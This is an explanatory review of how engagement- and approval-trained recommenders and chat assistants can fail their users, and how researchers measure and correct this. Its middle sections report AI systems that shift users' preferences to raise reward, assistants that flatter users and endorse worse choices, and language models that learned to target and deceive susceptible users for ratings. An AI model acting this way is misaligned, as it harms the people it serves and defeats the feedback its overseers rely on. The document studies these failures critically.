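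Now suppose 30 of the bestseller's readers also start engaging with the niche book. If they engage at strength 3, the weaker pattern rises only to 16.7 and the recommendations don't change. At strength 4 it reaches 20.2, and the recommender shows the four readers the niche book. Above strength 5, it would start showing the niche book to the participants too. Adding participants doesn't always help. If all 100 engage at strength 4, the weaker pattern drops to 7.8, because the two books then have nearly the same audience and the recommender can describe most of the table with one pattern.

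Fedorova and colleagues proved that a campaign can improve recommendations for the minority without making them worse for anyone else, under conditions on its size and strength. They then simulated a campaign using data from Goodreads, a site where readers list books. They fine-tuned a small language model to recommend young-adult titles, first on the true records of about 85,000 users and then on altered records in which 80 per cent of the readers of popular books also supported ten little-known authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended a book by Matthew Crow, one of the ten, to 7 per cent of the 15 test users who had shelved it. Afterwards, it recommended the book to all of them. Overall accuracy barely changed. The samples were small, with between 10 and 26 such users for each author, and a real campaign is unlikely to enlist 80 per cent of mainstream readers.

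The platform gains too if it counts engagement. In the invented example, the successful campaign adds 120 units, all from people who didn't want the book, to a total of 520. The four niche readers are better off, but the log is now a worse record of what the other 30 like. People running bots to promote a product could use the same method.

### Changing the preferences behind the score

Until now the user has had the same tastes throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what happens when the system can change them. Each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment, so a system that maximises total engagement adds up scores from a judge whose standards it can alter:

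total = Σₜ R(θₜ; what happens at step t)

Here θₜ is the user's state of mind at step t, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and R is how a user in that state rates what happens.

In their example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over ten steps the system scores 800 by converting him and 0 by leaving him alone. If Bob's original self would rate all ten at −100, the same history scores −1,000 by his original preferences. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total always converts him. Training favours whatever raises the total, so this can happen without any engineer intending it.

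Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences removes the reward for converting Bob, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the company collected its data, the highest-scoring policy would be to keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find that each either permits influence people would object to or is so cautious that the system's best option is often to do nothing. They also point out that the bad cases can't be identified from the mathematics alone. In a different story, the numbers for Bob could describe a welcome change of mind.

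Feedback also affects how people judge a feed on reflection, because someone who reviews his viewing history after a month of watching the feed has been influenced by it.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), illustrates how far what engages users can differ from what they originally preferred. The researchers simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer, and made users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a long-run score) to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers then scored the items users chose in three ways, one of which used the tastes the users would have developed under random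 recommendations, as a stand-in for natural change.

| Scored by | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run system got more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those that were easiest to satisfy. Judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, but less, so stopping a recommender from planning ahead reduces the problem without removing it.

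These users were artificial, and the researchers say they chose a setting in which the long-run system would act on its incentive. The experiment therefore shows that a system trained in the ordinary way can find and exploit such an opportunity, but not how often one arises on real platforms. As of 2022, nobody had measured how much harmful preference change recommenders cause in practice. A platform would struggle to measure it from engagement alone, because a user whose tastes the feed has transformed still counts as a success if he keeps clicking.

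### Chat assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants have a similar problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

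Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good. A/B tests that measure whether users like a model are poor protection against sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please users tends to do well on them.

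That update combined several changes, so we can't tell from it how much damage the ratings did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. This could be easy to miss in an average over all conversations. Filtering out bad responses during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. As with the recommender simulation, the size of the effect among real people is uncertain.

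Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for moving too far from the version they started with. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is small when the two versions produce the same responses with nearly the same probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose an odd response mistakenly gets a reward of a million. A model that gives it once in 100,000 conversations gains 10 in average reward while otherwise remaining almost identical to the original. When the tail is heavy enough, such responses are not extremely rare to begin with, so making them slightly more common adds almost nothing to the divergence.

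They found little sign of this in the two reward models they examined, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring gibberish also found little worth exploiting. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 while causing a very large divergence. These were fairly small open models, however, and the result concerns extreme flukes, whereas ordinary sycophancy can arise without them because raters who like agreement will reward it repeatedly.

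Models released in 2026 still change their advice to suit users. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases in which someone asks for advice about an elderly parent, a child or an animal, and tested seven models on them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. In some conversations the caregiver asked what to do and then followed up neutrally. In others, with the same medical facts, the caregiver said they wanted a clinically worse option. Among cases where a model gave appropriate advice when asked neutrally, the share in which its advice went wrong within five exchanges was 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points higher when the caregiver stated this preference than when they followed up neutrally.

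Most of the inappropriate advice came after the first response. Claude Sonnet 5 gave such advice in 7.1 per cent of these cases in its first response, 42.0 per cent by the second and 70.2 per cent by the fifth. In one case it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up milk, while stating its clinical objections. The caregiver's manner mattered much less than what they asked for. When the caregiver stated no preference, emotional pressure, claims of authority and other conversational styles raised the failure rate by only 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on average. But when a caregiver wanted the worse option and also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 33.9 to 65.2 per cent.

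A language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees checked 60 conversations and also found more failures when the caregiver wanted the worse option. The experiment measured how finished models behave, so it can't establish that training on approval made them behave this way. It does show a problem that approval ratings are poorly suited to detecting, because the person giving the rating is often not the patient. In 112 of the eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues compared a patient asking for the worse option with an adult child asking for it on the patient's behalf. Overall, they found no statistically clear difference in how much the request affected the advice, and the models often advised the adult child without asking what the parent wanted.

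## Measuring whether an engagement-trained system is failing its users

Engagement and approval ratings can both rise while users become worse off, so a platform needs another way to find out how its users are doing. The simplest is to ask people about posts they have just seen. Comparing the feed with an alternative is a stronger test, and randomly assigning people to different feeds is stronger still, because any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Experiments that limit people's use of a platform can show how much of that use they want, but they reveal less about the ranking.

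### Asking about items people have just seen

A platform can pick an item at random from those a user has just seen and ask whether they want more like it. Suppose it collects 1,000 answers about the items its formula scored highest and 1,000 about items with middling scores, and people say yes to 50 per cent of the top items and 58 per cent of the middling ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance. The formula is probably promoting things that people want less.

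Few users answer satisfaction surveys, and those who do may not be typical. If satisfied users are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, a feed that satisfies 50 per cent of its users will appear to satisfy 67 per cent, and one that satisfies 60 per cent will appear to satisfy 75 per cent. Both figures are far too high, but the gap between the feeds shrinks only from 10 points to 8.3. Surveys are therefore better for comparing two feeds than for judging one. Even the comparison fails if a change to the feed affects who answers, for instance by driving away the people who dislike it most.

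A survey of this kind also covers only the items users were shown. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, the enthusiast who values a niche item at 99 would report that the popular items were fine, but she wouldn't be asked about the niche item because she never saw it.

### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of tweets by asking 806 Twitter users in the United States about them. In February 2023, the users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The two sets had an average of 2.35 tweets in common.

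Participants rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about the Left and the Right. Some people took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 completed surveys.

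| Average rating | Chronological | Algorithm | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 = none) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 = none) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader (0 = none) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share of tweets expressing out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing side (0 = no change) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
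| Wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation (SD) here measures how much the average for a chronological list varies from person to person. Averages over ten tweets vary much less than single tweets, so the effects look larger on this scale than they would to someone scrolling. The 0.24 SD increase in out-group animosity (hostility from one political side towards the other) amounts to about one extra hostile tweet in every 32.

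All the differences in the table are statistically significant, even after correcting for testing 26 outcomes. The results were similar when GPT-4 labeled the tweets. The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back. Anger stood out most among political tweets, where the algorithm's choices expressed 0.75 SD more anger.

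The last two rows come closest to testing whether the algorithm serves its users. In the audit, people slightly preferred its tweets overall but liked its political tweets somewhat less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's own A/B tests showed that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer. They still wanted far more of its political tweets than they rejected, with an average of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

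Because each person rated both lists, differences between people can't explain the results. But the ratings record immediate reactions in a survey that took about half an hour, and users might otherwise have scrolled past many of these tweets. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. And someone can want to see more tweets like the one they just rated without concluding, on reflection, that an evening on Twitter was worthwhile.

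Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline ranked by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter chose, and they made readers happier. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so this kind of ranking could show people political content that agrees more with their own views.

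The side effect may partly reflect the small pool. An average score of about 0.5 requires at least half the answers to be "yes", so a typical person wanted around nine or more of the available tweets. Choosing ten tweets mostly meant dropping the unwanted ones. The pool may also have contained few civil tweets from political opponents, since Twitter's engagement formula had selected about half of it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

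Twitter, now X, has changed its ranking formula since the audit, so someone would have to repeat the audit to find out how today's feed compares with a chronological one.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

To test whether engagement ranking makes people more hostile to their political opponents, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms reduced reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or removed political advertising, and they didn't change polarisation either.

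These experiments are serious evidence against the view that feed ranking is a major cause of political hostility, because they were large and randomised and changed what people saw in everyday use. They are weaker evidence that the ranking serves its users, since people can waste time on a feed without changing their opinion of the other party.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest another reason for caution. The Meta study switched the algorithm off for people who already used it. If the algorithm had led them to follow certain accounts, posts from those accounts would still have appeared in their chronological feeds. Testing this requires people who have not been using the algorithm, and X had some because it lets users choose a chronological feed.

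The experiment ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active US users. About 24 per cent had been using the chronological feed, and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About 85 per cent said they did so most or all of the time.

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes. Neither change significantly affected partisanship, hostility between the parties or well-being.

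A likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Those who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and if they had gone back to their chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off didn't change the kinds of accounts people followed. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence, so audits like the one on Twitter may underestimate its total effect.

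Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that make them respond differently to the algorithm. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control.

The change in opinions also shouldn't be counted as a harm to users, because the experiment can't show whether someone who became more conservative after reading conservative posts was manipulated or persuaded. Its evidence about users' interests is that people used X more when the algorithm was on, with no measurable change in well-being.

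Comparing a chronological feed with an algorithmic one also can't show which feature of the ranking matters, because the two feeds differ in too many ways. On X in 2023, posts from news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, while entertainment made up 42.4 and 51.6 per cent respectively. A user might welcome some of these differences and dislike others.

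### Changing one part of the feed

Experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare, as Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. A browser extension removes that need by intercepting the feed before it reaches the screen, sending it to the researchers' server and displaying it in a new order. Researchers can isolate the effect of one kind of content by moving only those posts and otherwise keeping the platform's ranking.

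*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. These posts made up 10.6 per cent of the average feed.

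The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports two experiments, each with its own control group. After three days without changes, one experiment moved hostile posts down the feed for a week, while the other added more of them. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees and their emotions in the feed from 0 to 100 points.

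| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the opposing party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the opposing party, asked afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Emotions over the past week, asked afterwards | no significant change | no significant change |

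The post-experiment effects on warmth are uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. But warmth moved in opposite directions when the researchers removed hostile posts and when they added them, as it should if such posts affect it, and 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but people who had seen more of them did not report a significantly worse week. A platform that surveyed users only at the end of the week would therefore have missed the effect. The feelings may have faded by then, or a question about the whole week may not be sensitive enough to detect them.

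Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make feeds less hostile without losing engagement, but the researchers had told participants to use X every day, which may have kept some people from visiting less. They also didn't ask participants whether they preferred the new feed.

### Six months on three platforms

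*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their existing feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, although three of the rankings started late. Other researchers proposed three of the rankings through a competition. The organisers chose the other two, which use "bridging" classifiers designed to detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes the classifiers, partly funded those two.

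| Ranking | Change to the feed | People | Effect on hostility index (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves bridging posts and comments up | 1,312 | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults, outrage and similar material down | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | 1,391 | not significant |
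| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | 1,433 | not significant |
| Add News | Inserts stories from 95 credible news sources | 1,444 | −0.044 |

The hostility index combined party warmth ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, which makes the effect sound larger than it is because the national trend is only about 0.6 degrees a year. One-off interventions to reduce polarisation narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects probably don't last long, whereas a platform can run a ranking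 indefinitely.

The result could be a fluke. The researchers tested ten main outcomes at the 5 per cent level, so they would expect half a false positive on average even if the rankings had no effect. But the estimates for all five rankings had the same sign, and the overall effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

The results for use and experience matter more for judging whether a feed serves its users. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, or about an hour more over six months. These figures cover only desktop use, because the extension could not change or record what people did in the phone apps. If X had already tuned its feed to maximise time, outsiders shouldn't have been able to increase it by promoting other qualities. So it may be possible, at least on X, to make a feed less hostile without losing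 engagement.

An index of users' experiences on social media over the previous two weeks worsened by 0.038 SD, and there was no effect on well-being. Add News, which reduced hostility the most, also lowered the index the most, by 0.068 SD, followed by Challenging Stereotypes at 0.064 SD. The researchers suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The ranking that combined bridging with less toxicity reduced hostility without a statistically significant fall in the index.

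The researchers designed these rankings around their own idea of a good feed, which is a reasonable aim for society but is not the same as what users themselves would value. A platform that replaced engagement with social cohesion as its target would still need to check whether its users wanted the result.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would make more constructive posts. Creators might also learn to write posts that score well on compassion but are just as divisive, much as they learned to write clickbait.

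### Designing a test that can detect a small effect

A study comparing two groups of equal size needs about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting an effect of 0.18 SD, like the one on preferences for political tweets in the Twitter audit, would take about 485 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.027 SD would take about 21,500.

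Asking people the same questions before the experiment changes their feeds reduces the number of people needed, because it removes much of the variation between them. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. If r is 0.9, the 21,500 drops to about 4,100.

A platform can do this more easily than outsiders, since it can also change the phone app and draw on every available post. To test the weight its ranking formula gives to replies, it could randomly assign users to the current formula or to one without that weight, and ask both groups before and after the test whether their time on the platform was well spent. Stray and colleagues report that users usually take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a two-week test could be misleading. The platform should also try to survey people who stop visiting,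 so that the results don't reflect only those who stayed.

If removing the reply weight lowers time spent and raises ratings, the weight was probably adding time that people didn't value. If removing it lowers both, engagement was a fair guide to value for this change. If only time changes, the platform has learned little, unless the survey was large enough to rule out a meaningful difference in ratings.

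### When personalisation helps

In some field experiments, personalised ranking has benefited people. Donnelly and colleagues, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer compared personalised product rankings with a single bestseller list. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. The researchers estimated a model of how people search to infer what the retailer was optimising and how much shoppers gained. The retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus, which is the value of purchases to shoppers beyond what they paid.

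This is strong evidence against treating every system trained on behaviour as harmful. A bestseller list serves people with unusual tastes badly, as Besbes and colleagues' model would predict, and learning from their behaviour is a good way to find out what they want. Buying a sofa also takes more thought than watching another clip, and it costs money, so a retailer's data may reflect what people value better than a video app's data does.

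However, the estimate of consumer surplus infers what products are worth to people from what they search for and buy. If people often bought things on impulse and regretted them, the method would count some of those purchases as gains. The experiment establishes that personalisation helped people find things they chose to buy. Whether it also made them better off depends on how far their choices reflect what they value. A survey a month later, or a comparison of return rates, would help to test this.

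### Limiting use

People who want to use an app less may accept help cutting down, and researchers can measure how much help they take. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song did this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment on smartphone and social media use. They paid some participants to use social media less temporarily, and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

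Participants still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that some of their use was habit. Those offered optional limits also cut their use substantially. Someone happy with how much they used the apps would have little reason to set a limit. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

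The 31 per cent is an estimate from a model, and another model might give a different figure. It is an average, so it doesn't identify which minutes were unwanted or how much the user valued the rest. It also doesn't show how much of the unwanted use the ranking causes. Friends' messages, notifications and the habit of reaching for a phone would remain even if every feed were chronological.

Screen-time limits are unusually informative about what users want, because people set them in advance, when they are less likely to be tempted. Someone who watches car-crash videos in bed might set a twenty-minute limit on Sunday and try to override it on Monday night. Both actions would leave records that a platform could compare. The comparison would have to account for the fact that people sometimes set limits out of guilt and later decide, calmly, that they were too strict.

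In other experiments, people stopped using a platform altogether. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand. Deactivation removes friends, groups, news and advertising along with the ranking, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of training the feed on engagement from the overall effect of being on Facebook.

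### Courts and regulators

Legal findings on addictive design address different questions from these experiments. In the US verdicts of 2026, juries decided whether particular companies were liable under the law and evidence in each case, and courts can revise or overturn those verdicts. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to features including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok can respond to the finding before any final decision. To learn how much of any harm comes from the recommender, researchers would have to change the ranking while leaving the scrolling, autoplay and notifications as they are.

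## Choosing training signals closer to what users value

Experiments can establish that a feed is failing its users, but its engineers then need something better to train it on. They can look for it in five steps:

1. Name the target, including whose judgement counts and when.
2. List signals that might stand in for it.
3. Test each signal against the target.
4. Set weights on the signals that pass.
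5. Keep checking those signals once the system has begun to optimise them.

A video app might aim for users to say, three months from now, that their time on the app was well spent. "User satisfaction" would be too vague a target, because almost any result could count as success. The three-month answer is still a stated preference, but users give it at some distance from the temptation to keep watching.

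Much of the public information about alternatives to engagement signals comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. The main alternatives are survey answers about single items, controls such as "see less like this", return visits, and quality scores such as a classifier's estimate that a post is clickbait. A quality score is the same for every viewer, so it can help remove bad items but can't be used to learn what a particular person values.

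### Predicting survey answers

A platform can ask a random sample of users whether an item was worth their time and train a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Technically this is no different from predicting clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did it.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the model accounts for 4 per cent of the variation. The item it ranks first out of 1,000 would then score only 0.65 standard deviations above average on the survey. Some of the error comes from people answering inconsistently. If people asked twice gave answers that correlated at only 0.5, even a perfect model of their settled opinions would correlate at 0.71 with their answers, and a measured 0.2 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.28 with those opinions.

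Data is also scarce. Suppose an app asks one question for every 5,000 items it shows, a user sees 200 items a day, and people answer one question in ten. The app would get about three answers from that user every two years, so the model has to rely on other people who seem similar. Several platforms told the workshop that the same model did better on some kinds of content than others, such as cats versus politics.

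Non-response can also bias the training data. If cat lovers answer 4 per cent of surveys and news readers answer 1 per cent, the engineers can correct the balance by counting each cat lover's answer 25 times and each news reader's 100 times. This doesn't help if dissatisfied news readers are the ones who ignore the survey.

The wording of survey questions also matters. People mostly choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and so many items are "worth your time" that asking about it barely separates good items from very good ones. YouTube once tried to get round this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms also try different questions until they find one that correlates with their existing quality measures, and a harmless-sounding question can then justify a controversial change. A survey chosen this way is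 poor evidence of what users want, because the company picked it for agreeing with measures it already had.

### Controls and written requests

On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use any control besides the follow button. Putting controls on every item can raise that share, in one case by a factor of ten.

Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are happy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, compared two versions of a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72 per cent of people turned it on when it was off by default, but 35 per cent left it on when it was on by default. A platform that treated people's settings as their preferences would reach very different conclusions depending on which default it had chosen.

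Negative feedback is useful even though it is rare. Facebook trained a model to predict when users would dismiss a post, for example by clicking the X in its corner, and added the prediction to its ranking. Answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3 per cent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

A user could also write down what they want. "No football results until I've watched the match" is easy to say, but no button or click history would convey it. At the 2024 workshop, some participants speculated that a language model could turn such requests into changes to the feed. They doubted, however, that people who ignore a button would write whole sentences, and they noted that the model would need to know enough about each item to apply the request.

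A written request is still a stated preference, and the man in bed would probably ask for science documentaries. To test whether carrying out requests helps, a platform can delay them for a random half of the people who make them. If 2 per cent of a million users make a request, each group has 10,000 people, enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points in the share who say their time was well spent. The platform should also show people their request a month later and ask whether they stand by it.

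### Using one trusted signal as an anchor

Clicks, likes and replies all say something about value, but engineers usually have to guess how much. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimate it from data. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes V, so they link it to one rare behaviour that they trust, which they call the anchor. At Twitter they used the "See less often" button on notifications, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value:

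P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this reveals what other behaviours mean. Twitter had sent some notifications at random and chosen others with its algorithm. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users click on 4 per cent of the random notifications and 10 per cent of the chosen ones. They then click on 4 per cent of unvalued notifications, so they must click on 16 per cent of the valued ones for the chosen notifications to average 10 per cent. A million chosen notifications would therefore get 100,000 clicks, 80,000 on valued notifications and 20,000 on unvalued ones.

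Now suppose that 1,000 of the people who clicked then pressed "See less often", and that 2 per cent of them had also liked the tweet. The method assumes they are typical of everyone who clicked on a tweet they didn't value, so it infers that 400 of the 20,000 unvalued clicks came with a like. If there were 8,000 likes in total, the other 7,600 were on valued tweets, so a liked tweet has a 95 per cent chance of being valued. The same calculation works for watching a video or following a link. The ranking can then use P(V = 1 | everything the user did) as its training target, so nobody has to set weights by hand.

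The anchor has to meet three conditions:

- It must carry information about value, whatever else the user did.
- It must not influence the other behaviours. A button that people press last usually satisfies this.
- When someone presses it, it must mean the same thing whatever they did beforehand.

The engineers also have to draw the right diagram of which behaviours lead to which. Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted the model to three days of notifications for millions of users. They first left out the links from opening and clicking to "See less often", because users can press that button without doing either, but in practice people tend to open or click the notification first. The table gives the estimated chance that a user values a notification after each behaviour, starting from a prior of 0.5.

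| Behaviour | Without the links | With the links |
|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 | 0 |
| Clicked | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Without the links, a click seemed to be evidence that the user did not want the notification. Adding them makes the order look sensible and lets the model capture details that a weighted sum would miss. For example, a long stay in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen gives a 0.91 chance of value, compared with 0.64 after clicking on it within the app.

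The figure for replies is suspicious, given what X's former head of product later said about angry ones. The method assumes that people who press the button are typical of everyone who didn't want the item, but someone who is furious may reply without pressing it. Suppose there are 2,000 replies in the example and only 0.5 per cent of the people who pressed the button replied. The method then estimates that 100 replies came from people who didn't value the tweet, and gives replies a score of 95 per cent. But if 5 per cent of the 19,000 people who neither valued the tweet nor pressed the button had replied in anger, the correct score would be 52 per cent. The method has a similar problem with the man in bed, who never presses "See less often" on a car crash.

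A different anchor might not be safer. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered likes but rejected them because people also like tweets to bookmark them or end a conversation.

They don't report engagement figures, on the grounds that a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. Instead they take five kinds of evidence from the standard handbook on psychological testing. For a feed, this means checking whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value, whether people do them for the supposed reasons, whether the behaviours relate to one another as expected, whether the measure predicts outside evidence such as survey answers, and what happens when the platform uses it. They carry out only the third check, and they added missing links to the model after seeing implausible results. The links make sense, but because they adjusted the model until its results looked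 right, those results aren't independent support for it. Comparing its scores with survey answers that weren't used to fit it would be a much harder test.

### Return visits

People who get something out of an app tend to come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate such visits from impulsive ones by their timing. In their model, a user's rate of arrival at time t is

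λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))]

The sum runs over past sessions, each at its own time t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit without the influence of past sessions. Each session triggers an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through its value to the user, and both α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. The β terms set how fast each effect fades. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

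Suppose β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, with time in days, and a session triggers 0.25 extra visits through impulse and another 0.25 through value. Right after the session, impulse adds 1 to the arrival rate and value adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds 0.018 and value adds 0.092, five times as much. If sessions full of one kind of video are followed by a burst of quick returns and then nothing, the model attributes those videos to impulse.

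Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this sort identifies both effects if what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real platforms break this condition whenever they send special notifications to people who have stayed away. The evidence also comes only from artificial users who behave according to the model.

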